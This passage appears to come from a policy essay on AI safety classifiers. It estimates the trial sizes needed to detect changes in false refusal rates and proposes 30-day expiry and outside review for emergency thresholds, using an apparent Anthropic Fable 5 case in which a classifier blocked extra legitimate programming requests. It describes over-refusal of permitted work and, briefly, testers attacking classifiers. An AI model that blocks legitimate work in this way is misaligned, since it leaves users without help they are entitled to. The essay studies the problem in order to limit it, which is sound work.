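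The trial would need about 2,300 legitimate requests from a group under each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that group's false refusal rate from 2% to 1%. It would need more if a few people sent most of the requests. Missed harms are too rare to measure this way. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a trial with a million requests contains about ten harmful ones, and a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90% would usually change the number caught by at most one. The company therefore has to rely on testers who attack both classifiers. It should not run live trials on subjects where one answer could lead to mass deaths.

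#### Ending emergency settings

Tightening a threshold can take hours, while loosening it takes weeks of review and testing. An expiry date on emergency settings corrects some of this imbalance. For example, each setting could lapse after 30 days unless someone outside the team that introduced it agrees to renew it. The team would have to show what the setting had stopped, how many legitimate requests it had blocked and why a narrower rule would not work.

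Under this rule, the classifier Anthropic introduced when Fable 5 returned on July 1 would have come up for renewal on July 31. Anthropic could have argued for keeping it because it stopped the technique in over 99% of tests. But every weaker model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit that had caused the alarm, and the classifier was causing extra false refusals for programmers. A reviewer could reasonably have asked for a narrower classifier by a fixed date.

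Automatic expiry would be dangerous for the most serious subjects, because a block on help with biological weapons could lapse if staff were busy or missed a meeting. Those blocks should stay in place after the deadline, but the company should have to publish its reasons, report the false refusal rate for each affected profession and open a route to verified access. If the company misses a second deadline, an outside auditor could be given access to the blocked requests.
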